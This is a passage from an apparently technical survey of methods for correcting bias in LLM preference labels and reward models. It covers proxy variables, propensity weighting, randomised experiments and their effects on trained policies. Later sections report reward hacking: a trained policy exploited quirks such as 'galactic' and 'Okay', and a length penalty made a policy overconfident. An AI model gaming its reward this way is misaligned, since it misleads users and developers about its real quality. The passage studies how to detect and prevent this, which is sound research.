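| One | Same | 1.430 | 1.405–1.495 | About 10¹⁶ |
| Two | Same | 1.407 | 1.376–1.479 | 7.9–8.41 |

Using separate texts gave intervals that contained the true effect, and using the same text did not, even with two different models.

The next test used real notes and diagnoses from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, with simulated treatments and outcomes. Two language models, FLAN-T5 XXL and OLMo-7B-Instruct, supplied the proxies. Using FLAN-T5 for both notes gave more biased estimates than using a different model for each, although in theory one model is enough if the texts are independent given the patient's condition. Among patients with the same true diagnosis, the odds ratio between two valid proxies would be 1. For heart failure, it was 2.07 when one model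 supplied both proxies and 1.16 with two models. Chen and colleagues suspect that FLAN-T5 relied too much on its training and gave similar answers whatever the note contained.

Separate notes can also share other information. Radiology and nursing notes both described one patient's lung cancer, which was not among the recorded variables. For high blood pressure, the problem was instead the low accuracy of the models' answers (49% and 52%).

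Analysts can't calculate the odds ratio at a fixed value of U without observing U, so Chen and colleagues propose a check based on the observed odds ratio. If its confidence interval includes 1, the proxies may carry no information. If the interval extends above an upper limit, the proxies may share something besides U. In the main hospital results, two combinations of notes and models passed with a limit of 2, and both gave estimates with low bias.

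That limit would not suit every dataset. In the example with fresh and tired raters, time in the session and the catch pair are both valid proxies, yet their odds ratio is 3.3. With the weak version of the catch pair, the odds ratio is 1.12, which would pass with enough data. An upper limit can therefore reject informative proxies and accept weak ones, so analysts have to base it on how strongly they expect the hidden variable to affect both proxies.

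For preference labels, the hidden variable could be medical expertise, and the texts could be prompts a user wrote on two earlier days. Two language models, each reading a different prompt, would judge whether the writer was a medical professional. Nobody has tested this. If both prompts came from the same project, they could share information unrelated to expertise. A chat service that remembers earlier conversations might also use these prompts when it answers the new one. An earlier prompt that influences the new responses could still supply Z, but not W.

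Later research has applied proxies to other hidden variables. Besides presenting their own method, Egami and Shin describe methods for a hidden treatment or outcome, including one that Nakamura applied to text and image annotations in 2025.

### Reward models from clicks and upvotes

Researchers have also begun to train reward models on users' everyday actions, such as copying or upvoting a response. To handle bias in this feedback, they have borrowed techniques from recommender systems, mainly propensity weighting rather than proxy methods.

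Users sometimes give the wrong feedback, and they give feedback more often on responses they feel strongly about. CausalRM, a 2026 method from Wang, Pan and colleagues, addresses both problems. It changes the loss to account for the expected errors, then weights each example by the inverse of its propensity, the probability that a user gives feedback on that response. If striking responses get feedback 20% of the time and bland ones 5%, their weights are 5 and 20. Wang and colleagues report that the trained policies improved by up to 49.2% on safety benchmarks.

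This weighting gives every piece of feedback on a response the same weight, so it does not correct for a hidden difference between users who see that response. Suppose half of all users are experts, and 40% of experts like a response, compared with 80% of the others. If experts leave feedback 20% of the time and others 5%, experts supply 80% of the feedback. The recorded approval is then 48% with or without the weighting, while the true figure is 60%.

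*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a different method that is also called CausalRM. It divides a response's internal representation into factors that matter for reward and factors that do not, such as length and flattering phrasing. It does not correct for which users gave feedback.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, consider feedback that contains no clear negatives. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a user copies a response only if the user likes it and is also inclined to copy things. A response that nobody copied might therefore still be good. If a model estimates that 70% of users like a response and 40% are inclined to copy, the probability that a user who didn't copy it liked it anyway is

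0.7 × (1 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.58.

ImplicitRM trains the reward model with that response counted as 58% liked and 42% disliked, then updates both estimates and repeats.

The copying rate gives only the product of the two probabilities. A rate of 28% could mean a 70% chance of liking the response and a 40% chance of being inclined to copy, or the reverse. ImplicitRM's proof of unbiasedness assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct, but does not show that the data determine them. The method also assumes that liking a response and being inclined to copy are independent, given the prompt and response, though a hidden trait such as expertise could affect both.

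Wang and colleagues simulated copying behaviour from three labelled datasets so they could compare the reward model with the true labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the model explains.

| Dataset | Treating uncopied responses as disliked | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
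| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

On the first two datasets, some other methods had a smaller average absolute error than ImplicitRM. ImplicitRM's advantage over the simplest approach was largest when few satisfied users copied anything. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when 10% of satisfied users copied something and 0.10 when 90% did. Real copying behaviour might not follow the simulated pattern.

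Neither ImplicitRM nor the CausalRM for user feedback uses two-proxy identification. They correct for who responds and for missing or mistaken feedback, but only to the extent that the recorded text predicts these. They do not correct for confounding by an unrecorded user state.

### A small experiment and replayed outputs

Random assignment removes such confounding directly. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study a service whose users choose between several language models. A user who likes concise writing may pick a model known for it and then rate it highly, so each model's average score in the usage log comes from a different mix of users.

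They combine a small experiment, in which chance decides which model answers, with a simulator that runs any model on a stored prompt. The experiment provides a scoring rule, r*(x, m), the average score for output m on prompt x. This is in effect a reward model trained on randomised data. The value of model a on prompt x is then

q(x, a) = E[r*(x, M)],

where M is an output that the simulator produces with model a. Suppose that on one prompt, short summaries score 0.6 in the experiment and long ones 0.7. A model that writes a short summary 80% of the time has a value of 0.62, and one that does so 30% of the time has a value of 0.67.

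The proof assumes that the user's hidden state U does not affect the output once the prompt and model are fixed. Because the experiment assigns models at random, U is then unrelated to the model and the output among users with the same prompt, so r* averages over the same mix of users for every output. The scoring rule must also stay the same outside the experiment, and the simulator must reproduce the real models and produce only the kinds of output that the experiment covered. To average over prompts, the experiment needs the same mix of prompts as the target population.

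This argument does not use the usage log, so it holds however the log is confounded. No amount of logged data can replace the experiment, but the log can still reduce sampling error, and Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways to use it.

One test used 48 news articles, summaries from 20 models and scores from an AI judge, weighted to represent four kinds of user. The team simulated both the log and the experiment by resampling these scores. Each method recommended a model for each article, and the method's regret was the best model's score minus the recommended model's score. The table covers 48 combinations of settings. Excess regret is measured against the best method in each combination.

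| Method | How it uses the log | Average rank | Excess regret (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Pools logged and randomised scores, with a weight chosen on the randomised ones | 2.04 | 4.8 |
| OBS-Only | Trains on logged scores alone | 2.83 | 7.9 |
| EXP-Only | Ignores it | 2.90 | 8.8 |
| Grounded | Trains on logged scores, then corrects the result with randomised ones | 3.21 | 7.9 |
| CVCI-Residual | Trains on logged scores, then fits the remaining error on both kinds | 4.40 | 24.0 |
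| Representation-EXP | Learns a compact summary of the text, then trains on randomised scores | 5.62 | 77.6 |

With 20 randomised scores and 2,000 logged ones, EXP-Only, which uses only the randomised scores, had a regret of 0.0170, compared with 0.0128 for the best method that used the log. With 200 randomised scores, its regret was 0.0121, slightly lower than that of the best method that used the log. Small differences here mean little, because EXP-Only's regret with 20 randomised scores was 0.0170 in the runs with 2,000 logged scores and 0.0140 in those with 20,000, even though it does not use the log.

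The log alone also did surprisingly well, which suggests that the simulated confounding rarely changed which model looked best. The methods ranked differently at estimating each model's average score. With 20,000 logged scores, Representation-EXP had a typical error of 0.020, compared with 0.048 for OBS-Only and 0.084 for EXP-Only, although it made the worst recommendations.

A second test, on software repairs, showed why results vary so much. Representation-EXP summarised each repair by features such as its size and focus. It slightly beat the methods that used logged scores when users cared only about those features (regret 0.004 lower), but did worse when users cared mainly about whether the repair worked (regret 0.042 higher). Logged data helped when they contained information about the quality users were scoring, and a developer would have to check this for each task.

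### Random assignment or proxies

For paid raters, random assignment is usually the better choice. The platform only has to assign each prompt at random among the raters qualified to judge it. This removes confounding by fatigue, expertise and anything else about the rater, known or unknown, so the analyst doesn't have to identify the hidden variable or find two valid measurements of it.

Random assignment also needs fewer labels for the same precision. In the example of fresh and tired raters, about 22,000 independent labels from randomly assigned comparisons would estimate the length effect as precisely as the two-proxy method does with a dataset the size of NVIDIA's, and the raters would not have to judge a catch pair before each comparison. With the weak catch pair, the two-proxy estimate from that whole dataset is only as precise as one from about 1,100 randomised labels.

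Proxies are most useful when developers cannot go back and randomise. A company may have years of logged choices from raters who have since left, along with timestamps and catch pairs. Running the correction on those records costs far less than collecting new labels. Experiments on live users are harder to justify than experiments on paid raters, because some users get an answer from a model they would not have chosen. Jin and Syrgkanis note that such experiments tend to stay small for this reason.

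Randomisation works less well when users write their own prompts, because choosing the responses at random does not change who judges them. In the medical example, the recorded 76% support for the technical answer is correct if the target is what people who ask such questions prefer. To estimate the 60% support among all raters by randomisation, the service would have to show the prompts to other people, who might not know what the original user needed. With two valid proxies for expertise, it could instead estimate that figure from the existing labels, as long as enough non-experts had written similar prompts.

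Long conversations are another problem for Jin and Syrgkanis's design. A user's later messages depend on the user's goals and on earlier answers, so a simulator can't reproduce the conversation by running another model on the first prompt. Jin and Syrgkanis restrict their theorem to single responses and leave conversations to future work. Proxy methods don't need a simulator, but finding a proxy W that earlier responses have not affected is harder in a conversation.

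The labels in a randomised dataset still come from the workforce's usual mixture of fresh and tired raters. Developers who want the preference of fresh raters could use a bridge function and a reference group or, if they can still change the schedule, collect randomly assigned labels only at the start of shifts. Randomly assigning comparisons to raters doesn't help with length bias, for which developers still need edited responses or proxies for quality.

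Developers could also combine the two approaches by fitting the two-proxy correction to a large log, measuring the remaining error on a small randomised sample and shifting the estimate accordingly. Grounded does much the same with an uncorrected model. A large remaining error would suggest an invalid proxy or a badly fitted bridge. The randomised sample would also provide the direct test that two-proxy correction of preference labels still lacks.

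## What a corrected reward does to the trained policy

A randomised sample can show whether a correction recovers the target preference on comparisons like those the raters judged. But training a policy changes which responses the reward model has to score, because the policy moves towards responses that score highly, including kinds that were rare or absent in the labelled data.

### Responses that the labels did not cover

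In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used reward models learned from human preferences to train a Qwen model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, counselling patients and writing stories. On both tasks, the learned reward kept rising while the score on an outside benchmark peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for stories. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

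By looking at the policy's outputs, the team found habits that nobody would have thought to measure in the training labels, such as a bias towards "galactic". Every five steps, a second language model examined 32 responses and proposed a penalty for any undesirable habit that the reward model seemed to favour. With these penalties, the final benchmark scores were 3.80 and 60.5. Retraining the reward model on the discovered habits did not stop the policy from exploiting it.

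Updating the reward throughout training may work better than keeping it fixed. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trains a policy to imitate expert responses, using a reward that distinguishes those responses from the policy's own. With a fixed reward, the policy exploited length. Continually refitting the reward to the policy's current outputs reduced the distance between the distributions of policy and expert response lengths from 0.463 to 0.085 in one setting and from 0.482 to 0.065 in another (0 means identical). For preference labels, the equivalent would be to collect new labels and proxy measurements as the policy changes.

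### A length penalty that raised confidence

Correcting a reward can also create a new problem, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues describe in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Length, confidence and flattery are correlated with one another, and each carries some information about quality. If developers remove the effect of one on the reward, the policy may exploit another instead.

They tested this by using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model for 600 steps. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response, and ran each setting with four random seeds. The table gives the averages.

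| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, open-ended (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Separation of right from wrong answers by confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

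The length penalty shortened responses as intended without reducing multiple-choice accuracy. But at a penalty of 8, the policy answered far fewer open-ended questions correctly while stating slightly more confidence in its answers. Its confidence also became a less reliable predictor of which answers were right. These problems did not appear without the penalty, so ordinary training was not the cause. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which already tends to receive lower scores from reward models.

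The experiment gives stronger evidence of the damage than of its cause. Most of the rise in calibration error comes from the 15-point fall in accuracy rather than the 4-point rise in confidence. The team did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change, or whether the policy refused more questions. The 95% interval for open-ended accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52, and the experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The penalties were fixed amounts rather than estimates of how much the reward model overvalued length, so a more accurate correction might do less harm.

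A length penalty could also encourage flattery. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no clear effect on how often the policy gave in when a user challenged its answer.

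### What a fixed test set cannot reveal

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of existing responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the developers know the true reward of every response in it.

Suppose the true reward is quality, but the learned reward is length + confidence + quality, and a correction removes length. In the starting model's responses, each feature is normally distributed with variance 1. With a weight of 1 on the Kullback–Leibler penalty, training raises the average of each feature by the sum of its covariances with the features in the reward. If confidence and quality are uncorrelated, average quality rises by 1 + Cov(length, quality) before the correction and by 1 after it. The correction therefore changes average quality by −Cov(length, quality)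 and, by the same reasoning, average confidence by −Cov(length, confidence).

The table applies this to four starting models. It adapts the construction in the proof so that shorter answers are more confident, as in the experiment.

| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0 | +0.50 | Success |
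| −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.50 | 0.25 | +0.50 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | Overcorrection |

The rows differ only in the starting model. They use the same test set, learned reward, correction and true reward, so each test score is the same in every row.

Part of the loss in the last row occurs because the correction shrinks the whole reward, so the policy moves less far from its starting point and the divergence falls from 2 to 1. If the developers relaxed the penalty until the divergence was 2 again, average quality would be 1.41 above the starting model's, compared with 1.50 before the correction and 1.00 with the penalty unchanged. Developers should therefore compare policies at equal divergence as well as at equal penalty weight.

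Measuring ranking accuracy won't reveal such a change of scale, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number preserves the rankings. In the routing example, correcting the recorded labels for rater fatigue raised one reward gap from 0.58 to 1.39, a factor of 2.4. If every gap grew by that factor, the policy would behave as if the developers had divided the penalty weight by 2.4.

The theorem depends on the test set differing from the starting model's responses. If the developers test on samples from the starting model, they can weight each sample by exp(reward / penalty weight) to estimate how the trained policy will behave. This estimate is unreliable when training favours responses the starting model rarely produces.

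The result also concerns the worst case, and test accuracy still carries some information. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of picking the best of several responses, and 0.61 with those of proximal policy optimisation. *RewardBench 2* (2025) likewise found that its scores predicted best-of-several results well but reinforcement learning results poorly. Performance dropped when the reward model and the policy had different base models, or when the reward model had learned from different prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites further evidence that more accurate reward models do not always produce better policies.

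A matching theorem gives a sufficient test for identifying the outcome. Developers train one policy with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, then measure the change in true reward and in every other unwanted feature. The proof is short because these measurements also define the outcomes. The test is hard to run because developers need a trustworthy measure of the true reward on new responses and a complete list of unwanted features.

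### Published corrections under the same test

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two length corrections with five reward models, each used to choose among 64 answers to the same prompt. Regression on length reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled all the prompts, but within prompts it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Only the within-prompt correlation matters for training, because a policy always chooses between answers to the same prompt.

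Against selection by the uncorrected reward, selection by the corrected reward had a length-adjusted win rate significantly below 50% for two reward models (48.2% and 48.7%) and significantly above 50% for two others (50.4% and 51.2%). On mathematics questions, one model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The other correction, from Fein and colleagues, had a win rate of 51.5% to 54.4% for four reward models and 46.2% for the fifth.

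The team also surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference bias:

- In five, the policy's true reward fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes from the re-tests above.
- In twelve, the policy improved, but nobody measured the full range of other features that might have changed.
- In thirteen, the published results do not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's true reward.

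The twelve include the methods that edit responses, add length requirements to prompts, or pair prompts with the wrong responses. Their gains may be entirely genuine, but the published evidence cannot rule out substitution. No surveyed work measured the policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment.

### Whether proxies supply the missing assumptions

Most of these corrections remove an association between a feature and the learned reward. A causal correction would need the feature's direct effect on the true reward with the other features held fixed. In an appendix, Lamparth and colleagues argue that developers can identify this effect only by intervening on the responses or by making strong independence assumptions that preference data do not justify. Associations reveal which features matter only if each feature can vary separately from the others, no hidden cause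 affects both the features and the reward, and no effects cancel exactly.

The argument holds if preference data means only prompts, responses and labels. In the earlier length example, labels alone could not show whether raters liked or disliked wordiness, but two valid measurements of quality could. The argument does not rule out using proxies, because they are additional data.

Proxy methods also make strong independence assumptions, but these partly concern how the platform works, which developers control. For example, developers can show a catch pair before each comparison, but they have no similar way to ensure that length and quality share no hidden cause in ordinary text.

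The proxies available to the developers also matter. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that the condition of no hidden confounding is about who judges the texts, not what the texts contain. Catch pairs and session times can help with problems that come from the judges. The appendix is mainly about problems that come from the texts' content, which call for proxies for quality.

Even valid proxies leave several of the objections unresolved. They cannot supply variation that the responses lack. A very short answer cannot contain many exclamation marks, for example, so the data cannot fully separate length from exclamation marks. Proxies also recover the preference of a chosen group of raters, which may not be the true reward. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that people rate responses lower for expressing uncertainty. If rested raters do this too, a perfect correction for fatigue will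 leave that penalty in the reward, and the policy can exploit it.

The theorem also applies when identification is better. In the four-row example, the correction removed exactly the right amount of length, since length had no effect on the true reward, but quality still fell in two of the rows.

Weak proxies add to the risk of substitution because they may let developers correct for only some features. Suppose tiredness adds 0.2 × length + 0.2 × confidence to the learned reward, and the proxies are strong enough to correct only for length. If the two features have a correlation of −0.5 in the starting model, the bias raises the policy's average confidence by 0.1 before the correction and by 0.2 after it.

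### Measurements for a proxy-corrected reward

The tests of the bridge function described earlier apply to the labelled comparisons. To support a claim about the trained policy, developers would also need to report:

- **True reward on new responses.** Raters in the target state, such as rested raters, compare responses from policies trained with and without the correction. The platform assigns the pairs at random. An AI judge that supplied one of the proxies should not decide the result, because its errors may already be in the corrected reward.
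- **Other features of the responses.** These should include length, confidence, flattery and formatting, along with a search for unexpected habits like those that Baldo and colleagues found. The result can rule out substitution only among the features measured.
- **Scale and divergence.** Developers should give the spread of reward scores before and after the correction, and compare the policies at equal divergence from the starting model.
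- **More than one starting model.** The same correction can help one model and harm another.
- **Partial corrections.** Developers can train on (1 − c)L + cL*, where L* is the pseudo-label, for several values of c between 0 and 1. If a partial correction beats both the original labels and the full correction, the full one probably went too far.
- **The bridge function on the policy's responses.** Raters label a sample of the new responses while the platform records both proxies. If the errors L − h no longer average zero both early and late in the session, the bridge does not extend to these responses. Raters in every relevant state must judge some of them.

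Lamparth and colleagues recommend versions of the first five checks, and the check on the bridge function follows from how proxy methods work. The human comparisons would be the main expense. Detecting a win rate of 55% with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 780 independent judgements, and detecting 52% takes about 4,900. Most of the significant differences in the re-tests were about that small, so a test with a few hundred judgements would usually miss them.
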